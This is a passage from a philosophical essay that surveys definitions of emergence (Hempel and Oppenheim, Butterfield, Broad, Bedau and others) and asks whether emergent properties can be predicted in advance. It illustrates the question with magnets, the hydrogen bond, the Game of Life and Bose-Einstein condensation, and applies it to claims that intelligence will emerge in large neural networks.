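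The last omission is the theory needed to make the prediction. A solution of sarcolactic acid rotates the plane of polarised light, whose waves all vibrate in one plane. A chemist could not predict this from a list of the elements in the acid, or even from knowing that the molecule contains an asymmetric carbon atom, meaning one attached to four different atoms or groups. The chemist also has to know the law that a molecule with one such atom makes a solution rotate the light.

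Even weight, the usual example of a property that is *not* emergent, can be worked out from the parts only with the help of a law. Hempel and Oppenheim point out that people learned this law, that the weights of atoms add up, from experience, and that it is not exactly true according to relativity.

Their definition is therefore relative to three choices. Let *Pt* be the relation that settles what counts as a part, *G* the class of attributes we may use and *T* the theory. A property *W* of an object *w* is emergent relative to these choices if

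*T* + (the *G*-attributes of all the *Pt*-parts of *w*) ⇏ *W*(*w*),

where ⇏ means "does not logically imply". In *Reply to David L. Miller's Comments* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948), they compare calling an event unpredictable, without saying from what information, to saying that a line is parallel without saying to what. An astronomer can predict a lunar eclipse from the laws of motion and optics together with the positions and speeds of the Earth, Moon and Sun, but cannot do so from the laws alone.

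Under this definition, emergence is "not an ontological trait inherent in some phenomena", and a property can stop being emergent when the theory changes. The rotation of light by sarcolactic acid was emergent relative to chemistry until chemistry included the law about asymmetric carbon, although the acid itself had not changed. Emergence therefore depends on what is known, but it is not a matter of opinion, because once someone has fixed the parts, attributes and theory, whether the property follows is a question of logic. C. D. Broad's definition in 1925 was much stronger. It required that nobody could deduce the property "even in theory" from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation and in other combinations.

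### Novel and robust behaviour

In *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011), the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that is novel and robust relative to some comparison class. Under this definition, behaviour can be emergent even if it can be deduced. "Novel" means roughly that nothing in the comparison class shows the behaviour, and "robust" means that the behaviour stays the same under various choices of, or assumptions about, that class. The comparison class is often the parts of the system, but in other cases it is a series of similar systems of increasing size (Butterfield, *Less is Different*, 2011).

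He argues that people can often deduce emergent behaviour from a theory of the parts. This sounds contradictory, because a valid deduction only draws out what the premises already contain. He replies that something new can appear when the number of parts, *N*, goes to infinity, and that physicists can deduce what happens in that limit.

Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, illustrate this with the Ising model of a magnet. The model is a grid of sites, and each site has a "spin" that points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins have less energy if they point the same way, and an outside magnetic field favours one direction. With a single spin, the average value is

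⟨*σ*⟩ = tanh *H*,

where *H* is the strength of the field relative to the temperature. This is 0 when there is no field, about 0.76 when *H* is 1 and about 0.96 when *H* is 2. As the field changes from strongly negative to strongly positive, the average rises smoothly from −1 to +1.

In a grid of many spins below a critical temperature, each spin's neighbours hold it in place, so the magnetisation resists the changing field for longer and then flips over a narrower range of *H* around zero. The change gets steeper as the number of spins grows, but the magnetisation jumps from one value to another at *H* = 0 only in an infinite grid.

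The jump is novel in a strong sense, but real magnets contain a finite number of atoms. Butterfield and Bouatta therefore say that only a weaker novelty is physically real, in this case a rise so steep that it looks like a jump. Magnetic behaviour is also robust. Close to the critical temperature, the magnetisation follows a power law with the same exponent as the corresponding quantity in a fluid changing between liquid and gas, although the two systems have different parts.

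Butterfield notes that someone whose theory covers only finite systems cannot deduce the jump. In Hempel and Oppenheim's terms, the jump is emergent relative to that theory but not relative to one that includes the infinite limit. People have long argued over whether physics can account for such behaviour, partly because they have different theories in mind.

If Butterfield is right, Kulbashian's premise about hindsight has a gap. The magnet has behaviour that no single spin has, and physicists can deduce that behaviour from the rules for the spins. Difference in kind is not enough to make a property unpredictable, so Kulbashian needs some other reason to call it unpredictable.

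Butterfield admits that his definition is vague. People can disagree about which comparison class is appropriate, and whether a feature is striking enough to be novel is partly subjective. He doubts that "emergence" has a single best meaning.

### Two descriptions of one system

Carroll and Parola try to remove this subjectivity by defining emergence without using novelty or surprise. They compare two theories of the same system, a detailed one with states *a* and a coarse one with states *b*. Each theory has a rule, *E*ₐ or *E*ᵦ, that turns the present state into the state a moment later. A map Φ converts each detailed state into a coarse one, usually by discarding most of the information. The coarse theory emerges from the detailed one if, at least approximately,

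Φ(*E*ₐ[*a*]) = *E*ᵦ[Φ(*a*)].

In other words, we get the same result whether we follow the details and then summarise, or summarise first and then follow the summary. To find where the Earth will be next month, an astronomer could in principle track every particle in it and then calculate their centre of mass. Calculating the centre of mass today and applying Newton's laws to that single point gives the same answer and is much easier. Most other ways of discarding information would ruin the prediction, such as keeping the particles' positions but not their momenta.

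Carroll and Parola then classify emergence by the kind of map:

- **Featureless:** the detailed theory has no natural division into parts. Their example is the emergence of classical mechanics from quantum mechanics.
- **Local:** each part of the coarse description corresponds to its own group of small parts. Local emergence is *direct* if a short formula gives the map, as for the pressure of a fluid. It is *incompressible* if the map has to list the arrangements one by one. An example is the "glider" in the Game of Life, a pattern of cells that travels across a grid as the cells switch on and off.
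- **Nonlocal:** the coarse description contains things that are spread across the whole system. A treaty affects how countries behave, but nobody can point to the group of particles that makes it up.
- **Augmented:** the coarse theory has new variables that the details do not determine. This is close to strong emergence, while the other types are all weak.

The distinction between direct and incompressible emergence is meant to replace surprise as a criterion for emergence. People tend to find behaviour surprising when no short formula connects it to the parts, but the length of the formula doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. Mark Bedau's criterion, that the behaviour can be derived from the details only by step-by-step simulation, has a similar aim.

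Even so, Carroll and Parola do not settle whether emergence is metaphysical. They are inclined to call the coarse things real, because it is a substantial fact about a system that so little information predicts so much. *Towards a Theory of Emergence for the Physical Sciences* (2019) presents the opposite view. If a coarse theory only leaves out details, it describes some of the same facts as the detailed theory and nothing further. Any novelty is then in the description, so the emergence is epistemic. Ontological emergence would require novelty in what the theory describes. People who hold these two views can agree on every fact about a gas and still disagree about whether its pressure is metaphysically emergent.

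### Five hard cases

The table applies four of these definitions to five properties, some of which the definitions' authors did not discuss. It omits Wilson's account because applying that account requires first working out which powers each property has.

| Property | Minimal definition | Hempel and Oppenheim | Butterfield | Carroll and Parola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a water molecule | Yes, unless we exclude sums | No, given the atoms' weights and the law that weights add up | No, because atoms also have weight | Direct |
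| Pressure of a gas | Yes | No, given the molecules' motion and the kinetic theory of gases | Yes | Direct |
| Alignment of the spins in a magnet | Yes | No, given the spins, their interactions and a theory that includes the infinite limit | Yes | Direct |
| Shape of a large triangle made of four small ones | No | Yes, given only the small triangles' shapes and sizes; no, given their positions as well | No, because the parts are also triangles | Direct, but only trivially, since nothing moves |
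| A trained network's ability to add | Yes | No, given every parameter and connection; yes, given only their number | Yes, if the ability survives changes in the details of the network | Unclear until someone finds the map |

Gas pressure is a simple example of the disagreement. No single molecule has a pressure, so pressure is emergent by the minimal definition and by Butterfield's. Hempel and Oppenheim would call it emergent relative to the theories that came before kinetic theory, but not relative to kinetic theory itself, which lets physicists calculate pressure from the motion of the molecules.

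The triangle gives the reverse result. Four equal triangles can form a larger triangle or a parallelogram, so their shapes and sizes do not determine the shape of the whole. Relative to those attributes, the larger triangle's shape is emergent in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense, but it is not emergent by the minimal definition, because each part is also a triangle. The parallelogram's shape is emergent by both definitions.

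Liquidity is difficult too, although it has been a standard example of emergence for a century. McKenzie argues that a liquid and a gas do not differ in kind, because the right pressures and temperatures can turn one into the other without any sudden change. This is in tension with his own use of the wetness of water to introduce emergence. He suggests that emergence may be like Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of games, which resemble one another in overlapping ways without sharing an essential feature. Mathematical definitions have not removed the problem. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out that the existing formal criteria measure different quantities and can rank the same system differently.

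Whether the network's ability to add is emergent in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense depends on what information we start with. Someone who knows every parameter and connection can calculate the network's answer to all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and see whether it adds correctly, so the ability is not emergent relative to what they know. It is emergent for someone who knows only how many parameters the network has, because they can't do this calculation. A prediction that intelligence will emerge at a certain size also starts with only the number of parameters.

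Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, compares the arithmetic of large language models to temperature, because both appear only at a sufficient scale. Random fluctuations blur the temperature of *N* particles by a fraction of about 1/√*N*, which is 10% for a hundred particles and 1% for ten thousand. Physicists can use this formula to work out how many particles are needed for temperature to be a useful quantity. The comparison does not include a similar formula for arithmetic, so it cannot be used to predict how large a network must be to add.

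### What remains of the "metaphysical category"

Kulbashian's description of emergence as a metaphysical category fits definitions like Wilson's, which concern the powers things have, but not those like Hempel and Oppenheim's, which concern what people can deduce. Calling emergence metaphysical therefore already favors the first kind of definition. Kulbashian's premise about hindsight is closer to the second, because it makes emergence depend on what people could have predicted.

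The choice also changes what it means to say that intelligence will emerge from a large enough network. In Hempel and Oppenheim's sense, it means that intelligence will appear and that no current theory derives it from the chosen facts about the parts. In Wilson's sense of weak emergence, it means that the network's intelligence will have some of the powers of its physical state. Neither the lack of a derivation nor the shared powers are a reason to expect intelligence to appear.

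Butterfield's definition comes closest to supporting a prediction, because it requires robustness. If intelligence stays the same across large changes in what a system is made of, as critical exponents do between magnets and fluids, then its presence in brains would be some evidence about artificial networks. But physicists established this robustness for magnets and fluids by measuring the exponents and explaining why they agree. Someone making the same argument about intelligence has to show which differences between a brain and an artificial network don't affect it.

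## The British emergentists: a version with testable claims

Between 1843 and 1925, a group of British philosophers held that some wholes, such as chemical compounds and living bodies, obey laws that nobody could work out from the laws for their parts. This made emergence part of a theory about the laws of nature that was definite enough to be wrong. Physicists later derived the bond between two atoms, which would have been impossible if the theory were right.

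### Mill, Lewes and Alexander

John Stuart Mill began with the way causes combine. If one force alone would move a body 3 metres north and another would move it 4 metres east, the two together move it 5 metres, to the point it would have reached if they had acted in turn. In *A System of Logic* (1843) Mill called effects that add up in this way "homopathic". Chemical reactions seemed to him to be different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the reaction

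NaOH + HCl → NaCl + H₂O,

in which a caustic alkali and a strong acid turn into table salt and water. No way of adding the effects of the alkali to those of the acid gives the effects of salt water. Mill called such effects, and the laws about them, "heteropathic".

Mill thought heteropathic laws add to the older laws without breaking them, so a plant still obeys the law of gravity. He expected scientists to deduce many facts about living things from a few simple laws of life, but he ruled out deducing those laws from the laws of the ingredients. His ally Alexander Bain went further in 1870 and suggested that certain arrangements of matter bring new forces into action.

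Lewes coined "emergent" in 1875 as a new name for Mill's heteropathic effects. In *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism*, the best-known history of the movement, McLaughlin (1992) describes the name as Lewes's main contribution.

Samuel Alexander wrote in 1920 that people must accept emergent qualities with "natural piety", a phrase from Wordsworth, because these qualities have no explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim later attacked this attitude as stifling. Yet Alexander may have claimed less about matter than Mill did. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, he thought that someone who knew only physics but had unlimited powers of calculation could predict where all matter would go, including the matter in living bodies. That person would still not know which qualities, such as life or mind, accompanied the motion. McLaughlin instead takes Alexander to believe in special laws of behaviour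 for complex things, but admits that Alexander's texts seem to conflict. If Alexander's emergent qualities make no difference to where matter goes, no measurement of moving matter could be evidence against them.

### Broad's definition

Broad (1925) gave the most careful version of the doctrine in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, a chapter of *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*. He asked why living bodies behave so differently from lifeless ones, and compared three answers. Some vitalists believed that living bodies contain an extra component, the entelechy. Mechanists believed that anyone who knew enough about the parts and their arrangement could deduce how the body behaves. Emergentists agreed with the mechanists that there is no extra component, but denied that the deduction is possible.

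Suppose a whole consists of parts *A*, *B* and *C* in an arrangement *R*, and all wholes of this kind have a certain property. Broad calls the property emergent if nobody could deduce it, "even in theory", from the most complete knowledge of *A*, *B* and *C* in isolation or in other wholes that do not have the form *R*(*A*, *B*, *C*). In present-day terms, this is a kind of strong emergence.

The words about other wholes are essential. Broad pointed out that even the combined flow from two taps does not follow from the flow of each alone. If one tap delivers 6 litres a minute and the other 4, the two together may deliver less than 10 if they share a pipe. People predict the total using a rule they learned by watching other taps. Broad let the mechanist use any such rule, provided it came from other wholes. The weight of a compound is therefore not emergent, since chemists learned from other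 things that weights add up. Hempel and Oppenheim argued that Broad's view would make weight emergent, because this rule is itself a discovery. McLaughlin replies that Broad knew the rule was a discovery and had said so.

Broad contrasted a clock with silver chloride. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict how it will behave if he knows how it is built and has studied springs and wheels elsewhere. As far as anyone knew in 1925, someone who had studied silver, chlorine and all their other compounds would still have to examine a sample of silver chloride to learn its properties.

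Broad thought that the elements of silver chloride and their arrangement completely determine its properties, so every sample behaves alike. But he thought the law connecting the elements with those properties might be basic, meaning that it follows from no other law. He called such a law "trans-ordinal", because it links one level of organisation with the next. Another example would be a law that all bodies with a certain chemical make-up and structure can reproduce.

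### What the claim forbids

Chemists in 1925 could not calculate the properties of most compounds, but that alone did not make those properties emergent. To set aside human limits, Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If the mechanists are right, the archangel can work out that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, with three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom, and that ammonia is a gas that dissolves readily in water. If chemistry is emergent, he can work out none of this without a sample. Deducing a compound's properties from its particles would show that Broad's claim is false for that compound.

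McLaughlin restates the claim in terms of forces. Take three particles, and let *F*₁₂ and *F*₁₃ be the forces that the second and third would each exert on the first if the other were absent. The total force on the first is

*F*₁ = *F*₁₂ + *F*₁₃ + *F*₁₂₃,

where *F*₁₂₃ is any extra force that arises only when all three are together. For a mechanist of the strictest kind, *F*₁₂₃ is always zero. An emergentist expects a basic force of this sort in some arrangements, such as those in molecules or cells. McLaughlin calls it a "configurational force". Broad did not use the term, but McLaughlin argues that his view commits him to such forces, because chemical reactions and breathing both involve moving matter.

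Configurational forces would be consistent with Newton's laws, because *F* = *ma* relates the total force on a body to its acceleration, whatever the source of the force. They would also be consistent with the conservation of energy, since particles could have potential energy that only certain arrangements release. Whether they existed was therefore a question for experiment and calculation.

A successful deduction would refute the claim, but failing to find one would not prove it. Broad conceded that whenever a law about the movements of matter looks basic, the only reason may be that people know too little about the fine structure or are not good enough at mathematics to deduce it.

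### How physicists derived the bond in the hydrogen molecule

In Broad's day nobody knew why atoms bond. The chemist Walther Nernst reviewed forty years of research in 1909 and reported that it had produced no real answer. He thought there was probably some attractive force besides the electrical ones. Hydrogen atoms, for example, are electrically neutral, yet two of them hold together strongly, and a third does not join them.

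In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied Schrödinger's equation, then a year old, to the problem. A hydrogen atom has one electron around a nucleus. The equation describes the electron by a wave function, whose square gives the probability of finding the electron at each place. Let *a* be the wave function of an electron belonging to nucleus *A*, and *b* the wave function of an electron belonging to nucleus *B*. If the atoms are far apart, *a*(1)*b*(2) describes the pair, with electron 1 at *A* and electron 2 at *B*.

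Heitler and London fixed the distance between the nuclei, calculated the energy of the whole system, and then did the same for other distances. If the energy is lowest at some particular distance, the atoms form a bond of that length. The product *a*(1)*b*(2) alone gives a bond with less than a tenth of the measured strength. But electrons are identical, so *a*(2)*b*(1) describes the pair equally well, and the theory requires a combination of both:

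*ψ*₊ = *a*(1)*b*(2) + *a*(2)*b*(1)

*ψ*₋ = *a*(1)*b*(2) − *a*(2)*b*(1).

With the minus sign, the energy rises as the atoms approach, so they repel each other. With the plus sign, the energy falls to a minimum, which is the bond, and rises again only when the atoms are very close.

The sign also changes where the electrons are likely to be. Halfway between the nuclei, the density of electrons differs from that of two separate atoms laid side by side by a factor of

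(1 ± *S*)/(1 ± *S*²),

where *S* measures how far *a* and *b* overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. At the real length of the molecule *S* is about 0.75. The plus sign then gives 1.12, or 12% more electron density between the nuclei, where an electron is attracted to both. The minus sign gives 0.57, or 43% less.

The plus sign is possible only if the two electrons have opposite spins. This follows from Pauli's exclusion principle, which physicists had found by studying the spectra of single atoms. Because spin has only two values, a third hydrogen atom's electron cannot pair with both of them, so hydrogen forms H₂ and not H₃. Heitler and London used the same method to find that two helium atoms, whose electrons are already paired, repel each other.

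The calculated bond was about two-thirds as strong as the real one and slightly too long. In 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge used a more flexible wave function and came within about 1% of the measured strength. By the 1960s Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz had calculated a strength that disagreed slightly with the best measurement. Gerhard Herzberg measured the molecule again in 1970, and his result agreed with the calculation.

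If chemistry were emergent, Broad's archangel could not have carried out a derivation like the one from 1927. That derivation starts from the charges and masses of the particles, Schrödinger's equation and the exclusion principle, all of which physicists had learned from systems other than the hydrogen molecule.

Broad was partly right, however. He doubted that anyone could explain bonding by adding up what each electron does separately, and nobody has. Most of the bond's strength appears only when a single wave function describes both electrons together. McLaughlin therefore concludes that quantum mechanics superseded both emergentism and mechanism. He adds that it does not strictly rule out configurational forces. Schrödinger's equation requires a list of the energies in the system, and a physicist could add an energy that exists only in molecules. The calculations succeed without such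 energies, which is the evidence against them.

### Molecular biology and the end of the movement

Broad had suggested reproduction as a property that might need its own basic law. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA, the molecule that carries inherited information. It has two strands, joined by pairs of chemical bases. Adenine on one strand pairs with thymine on the other, and guanine pairs with cytosine. Each strand therefore fixes the sequence of the other, so a cell can separate them and build a new matching strand for each. The pairs are held together by electrical attractions, as other molecules are. This explains how cells copy inherited information without appealing to any special force of life, though it does not deduce a whole organism from physics.

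McLaughlin believes that these discoveries, not a philosophical mistake, brought the movement down. Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute this in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*. They searched the literature of the period and found no text that treated quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism. Several writers thought it supported emergentism. Niels Bohr, a founder of quantum theory, wrote in 1933 that biologists must take the existence of life as a starting point that they cannot explain. Hilbert and Sartenaer attribute the decline to philosophers' criticisms. Stephen Pepper, for example, argued in 1926 that emergent properties either reduce to physical ones or have no effect on them. Other critics found "natural piety" unscientific.

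This is good evidence about why philosophers lost interest, and it weakens McLaughlin's history. Hilbert and Sartenaer set aside whether Broad was right about chemistry. The evidence has little bearing on that question, because a calculation can refute a claim even if its supporters never hear of it.

### Is chemistry really deduced from physics?

Some philosophers of chemistry object that the deduction is still incomplete. Hydrogen is the easiest molecule, and for larger ones chemists rely on approximations. They usually hold the nuclei still, as Heitler and London did, which means choosing an arrangement of the nuclei before the calculation begins. Acetone and propionaldehyde, which Broad mentioned, have different chemical properties, but a molecule of either contains three carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, so the full Schrödinger equation for the ten nuclei and 32 electrons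 is the same for both. To calculate the properties of acetone, a chemist has to put in the structure of acetone, and critics say this assumes part of what physics was supposed to explain.

The gap raised in the objection is real, but deducing acetone's properties from its structure is still enough to refute Broad's claim. His definition already gives the mechanist the arrangement of the parts, just as someone predicting a clock's behavior knows how it is built. Broad also dismissed mathematical difficulty as a "trivial qualification", since the archangel would have no trouble with it.

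Hendry defends a related position in *Prospects for Strong Emergence in Chemistry*, arguing that the physical explanations of structure and bonding are consistent with strongly emergent chemical properties, through which the whole molecule affects its parts. McLaughlin could agree that they are consistent, because he makes the same point about Schrödinger's equation, but this doesn't show that such properties exist. To revive Broad's claim, someone would have to find a property of a compound that an accurate calculation gets wrong even when it includes the right structure. This seems unlikely for small molecules, for which the calculations are best. Nobody can do the calculation for a whole cell, so the case against special forces in cells is extrapolated from simpler systems.

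Broad made one claim that quantum chemistry does not affect. He thought that the archangel could predict every change in the nose of a person who sniffs ammonia, but not what ammonia smells like. In his view, laws that connect matter with such experiences *must* be emergent. Predictions about which problems a system can solve do not depend on this claim about conscious experience.

### A theory without a forecast

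Broad's definition of an emergent property only sorts properties into kinds. His theory was that the properties of compounds such as silver chloride are emergent, which he presented as plausible but not proven. Kulbashian's description of emergence as a category and not a theory fits Broad's definition but leaves out his theory, in which he specified which deductions would fail.

Even if the claim had been true, it would not have helped anyone forecast intelligence. Suppose that a basic law connects certain arrangements of neurons with intelligence. Broad held that people can discover such a law only after observing an instance of the higher-level thing, and that the law for silver chloride extends only to other samples of silver chloride. A law learned from brains would therefore apply to other brains, but nobody could assume that it covered an artificial network, which has different parts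 in a different arrangement. Even Broad's archangel could study every small network and know every parameter of a larger one without knowing whether the larger one would be intelligent.

Broad thought new kinds of behaviour could appear at certain levels of complexity, but his view includes no rule for predicting which complex systems will produce them. Heitler and London had such a rule for atoms, under which two hydrogen atoms bond and two helium atoms do not.

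## Whether emergent behaviour can be predicted before it is seen

Kulbashian's premise about hindsight is that "by necessity" nobody could have predicted an emergent property from the properties of the parts. The one exception he allows is that someone who has already seen a property emerge in a similar system can guess that it will emerge again. He thinks the guess is likely to be wrong, because small differences between complex systems can easily invalidate it. His premise is false if anyone has ever worked out an emergent property before seeing it in any system.

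### Foreseeing and deducing

The statistician Cosma Shalizi distinguishes two meanings of "predict" in his notebook *Emergent Properties* (2025). One is to foresee something, by making a statement about the future that turns out to be true. The other is to deduce it from a theory of the parts, even if people have known about it for centuries. Heitler and London deduced the bond in the hydrogen molecule but did not foresee it, since chemists already knew that hydrogen atoms bond.

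Shalizi thinks foresight matters little for defining emergence. Scientists usually invent a theory of the parts to explain something they have already noticed. If "emergent" meant "not foreseen", whether a property was emergent would depend on what people happened to notice first. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, for example, decades before Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer explained it in 1957. McKenzie points out that knowledge of the experiments guided their theory, so it was more a "post-diction" than a prediction.

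Predicting behaviour in advance matters more for claims about artificial networks, because nobody has yet observed the intelligence that people expect from them. Deriving a result after it has been observed is weaker evidence that it could have been predicted, since a theorist who knows the answer can choose approximations that lead to it.

Shalizi adds that people can know only that they have failed to predict a property from the parts with their present abilities, not that it is unpredictable. McKenzie reports that experimenters found most new states of matter without a prediction to guide them, although theorists already knew the laws for the particles involved. Superfluid helium, which flows without friction, and quasicrystals, whose atoms form an orderly pattern that never repeats, both came as surprises. He also lists a few states that theorists predicted first, such as topological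 insulators, which conduct electricity on their surfaces but not inside. These few refute the claim that emergent properties are unpredictable "by necessity", but such predictions are rare.

Like Hempel and Oppenheim, Shalizi thinks that whether emergent behaviour can be predicted depends on which facts about the parts people may use. If those facts include how the parts interact, a property that nobody could derive from them would be a serious problem for reductionists, and he asks whether anyone knows of a good candidate.

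### Reduction without construction

The physicist Philip Anderson gave the best-known statement of the difficulty in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys a few fundamental laws, but denied that someone who knows those laws can "reconstruct the universe" from them. Scientists may be able to trace a phenomenon back to the laws once they have seen it, yet be unable to predict it from the laws beforehand.

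One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen slips through the base and back about 30 billion times a second, so over time it spends as long on one side as on the other. This matches the laws of motion, which are the same for both sides. Phosphine has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and it turns inside out only a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it turning inside out at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms, and the sugars that living things make all twist the same way and never reverse.

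The same laws apply in every case, but the larger molecules stay in a state that lacks the laws' symmetry. Physicists call this broken symmetry. It becomes exact only in the limit of infinitely many particles. Anderson argued that nobody could derive it from the laws by computer, because they would have to solve a problem with infinitely many bodies and then apply the answer to a finite one.

He cited superconductivity as evidence, since physicists had every law they needed to explain it 30 years before they did. He remarked that an intelligent creature made of gas might find an ordinary crystal more baffling than superfluid helium. People grow up with crystals, so they don't find them baffling.

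Anderson's argument supports a weaker claim than Kulbashian's. The thirty-year delay shows that the explanation was hard to find, but physicists found it using laws they already had. Anderson expected construction to be "all but impossible" in complex systems, yet his article mentions an exception. Once physicists understood the broken symmetry in superconductors, Brian Josephson predicted in 1962 that a current should flow between two superconductors across a thin insulating barrier without any voltage. Anderson and John Rowell observed the effect the following year. Josephson started from a theory of the superconducting state as a whole, which had taken others decades to find, rather than from the behaviour of single electrons.

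### Outcomes that need a simulation

Some philosophers have looked for a kind of unpredictability that more knowledge could not remove. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, applying the rule step by step. This is narrower than the usual sense of the term.

His main example is the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. If the only living cells are three in a horizontal row, the two end cells have one living neighbour each and die. The middle cell has two and survives, while the cells directly above and below it have three each and come alive. The row is now vertical, and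 the same rules make it horizontal again at the next step. Anyone can therefore predict, without working through the steps, that the row will be horizontal after a million of them.

The R pentomino starts with five living cells, but it grows irregularly and throws off gliders. Nobody knows a shortcut for predicting whether it grows forever. People ran it and found that it settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau argues that this need for simulation is a fact about the system and not a human weakness, since a being with unlimited speed would still have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's objection that defining emergence by what people can derive makes it a matter of knowledge. Bedau concedes that he has no proof that no shortcut exists for the R pentomino.

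Even if no shortcut exists, the outcome is not unpredictable in the sense Kulbashian's argument requires. Bedau says that people can predict weakly emergent states, at least in principle, by running the simulation. They can also learn statistical regularities, for example by measuring how often a glider soon appears across many random starting patterns, then using that rate to forecast how often one will appear in new random patterns.

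*Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) criticises computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's name for the idea behind Bedau's definition. A process is irreducible if no formula or other computation reaches its result faster than the process itself. Tabatabaei Ghomi introduces the idea with a reducible process, in which a bacterium and all its descendants divide once per generation. After ten generations there are 1,024 bacteria. A program that adds them one at a time needs 1,023 additions, and one that doubles the total each generation needs ten doublings. The formula 2ⁿ takes only four multiplications. Three successive squarings give 2², 2⁴ and 2⁸, and multiplying 2⁸ by 2² gives 1,024.

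He argues that irreducibility rules out much less than people think:

- **All cases at once.** Patterns in the Game of Life can act as a general-purpose computer, so by a theorem of Alan Turing's no single procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Many separate procedures could still give the right answer for large classes of patterns.
- **Unlimited time.** Computer scientists rank methods by how the work grows as a problem gets larger. A method with the best possible ranking is certain to beat the others only on large enough problems, so a lower-ranked method may finish first on the problem at hand.
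- **Perfect precision.** Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld merged neighbouring cells in some irreducible systems of this kind and found that the blurred pattern followed a simpler, reducible rule.

Real predictions never meet such standards. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that are always certain and always wrong. Suppose it rains ten days in a row and two forecasters each get six of the days right. One is always 60% confident and scores 0.48, while the other is always 90% confident and scores 0.66. Both have some success, and the score measures how much. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that defenders of irreducibility face a dilemma. If they demand perfect prediction, everything in nature is unpredictable and therefore emergent. If they accept good but imperfect prediction, irreducibility no longer guarantees unpredictability.

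A good approximation is not always available. In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, Schmickl (2022) tested models that predict large-scale properties of the Game of Life. Simple large-scale models worked once he had fitted them to simulation data, but a model that started from the individual cells failed significantly. The rule for the cells still determines everything that happens on the grid, although the paper's title suggests that such properties are strongly emergent. The failure shows that one way of averaging over the cells loses something important, and that people may have to watch a system before they know which summary will work.

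### Social science

Lohse (2025) argues in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability* that simulation can predict some emergent behaviour even in social systems, where unpredictable behaviour seems more likely. One example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two types of people live on a grid and each person moves if too many neighbours, say more than 70%, are of the other type. The grid separates into uniform neighbourhoods even though everyone would accept living in a mixed area. Nobody can tell this from the rule alone, but a computer can simulate it in seconds. If a real town resembled the model in all relevant respects, researchers could forecast its segregation years ahead. Lohse thinks this counts as prediction, because otherwise most forecasts of complex systems would not count either.

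Lohse then examines three arguments that some social phenomena are unpredictable in principle. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that an organisation's response to, say, a tax reform depends on internal structures built up over its history, which outsiders cannot know in enough detail. Lohse replies that researchers can learn a good deal from interviews and documents, and make rough forecasts from patterns common to many organisations without knowing what any member is thinking.

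Another argument is based on chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow until they change the outcome completely. In November 1989, for example, a spokesman's improvised answer at a press conference led to the opening of the Berlin Wall, which nobody had forecast even a month before. Lohse objects that establishing chaos in the mathematical sense requires a model whose equations fit the system and show this sensitivity, not just a dramatic story. He finds no uncontroversial example in social science, where even the case of stock markets is disputed.

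The remaining argument applies Broad's view of chemical compounds to societies. It holds that individuals and social wholes may be connected by laws that people can learn only by observing each kind of whole. Lohse accepts that this is possible. But Broad's view was persuasive in the 1920s because chemists knew a great deal about atoms and still could not derive the properties of compounds. Social scientists know far less about individuals, so their failure to derive the properties of social wholes may only reflect missing information.

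Lohse's replies depend on accepting rough forecasts, and he admits that it is unclear how accurate a forecast has to be. The replies show that nobody has established unpredictability in principle, but they don't show that social scientists can predict much.

### Bose–Einstein condensation and Turing patterns

In 1924 the physicist Satyendra Nath Bose found a new way to count the states of light, which treats two arrangements as one if they differ only by a swap of identical particles. Albert Einstein applied the method to atoms and found that a gas of them should change abruptly when it is cold enough, even if the atoms exert no forces on one another. The states of motion above the lowest one can hold at most

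*n*ₘₐₓ = 2.612/*λ*³

atoms per unit of volume, where *λ* is a wavelength that quantum theory assigns to the atoms and that grows as they cool. When the gas is denser than this limit, the surplus atoms all collect in the lowest state. For a gas in a box, the fraction in that state is

1 − (*T*/*T*𝒸)^(3/2),

where *T* is the temperature and *T*𝒸 is the temperature at which the collecting starts. At half that temperature, about 65% of the atoms are in the lowest state.

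No single atom can undergo such a change, so the condensation is emergent by the minimal definition. When Einstein published his result in 1924 and 1925, nobody knew of a system that behaved like this, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Bose-Einstein Condensation in Alkali Gases* (2001). In 1938 Fritz London suggested that it caused the superfluidity of helium, but helium atoms interact so strongly that the link was hard to establish. The first condensate in a dilute gas came seventy years after the prediction. Eric Cornell and Carl Wieman's team made it from rubidium on 5 June 1995, according to CU Boulder, where they worked.

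Theorists also predicted how large a lithium condensate could be. Lithium atoms attract each other, so a condensate with too many of them collapses. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports a theoretical limit of about 1,400 atoms, and the condensates in Randall Hulet's successful experiments contained no more than about 1,000.

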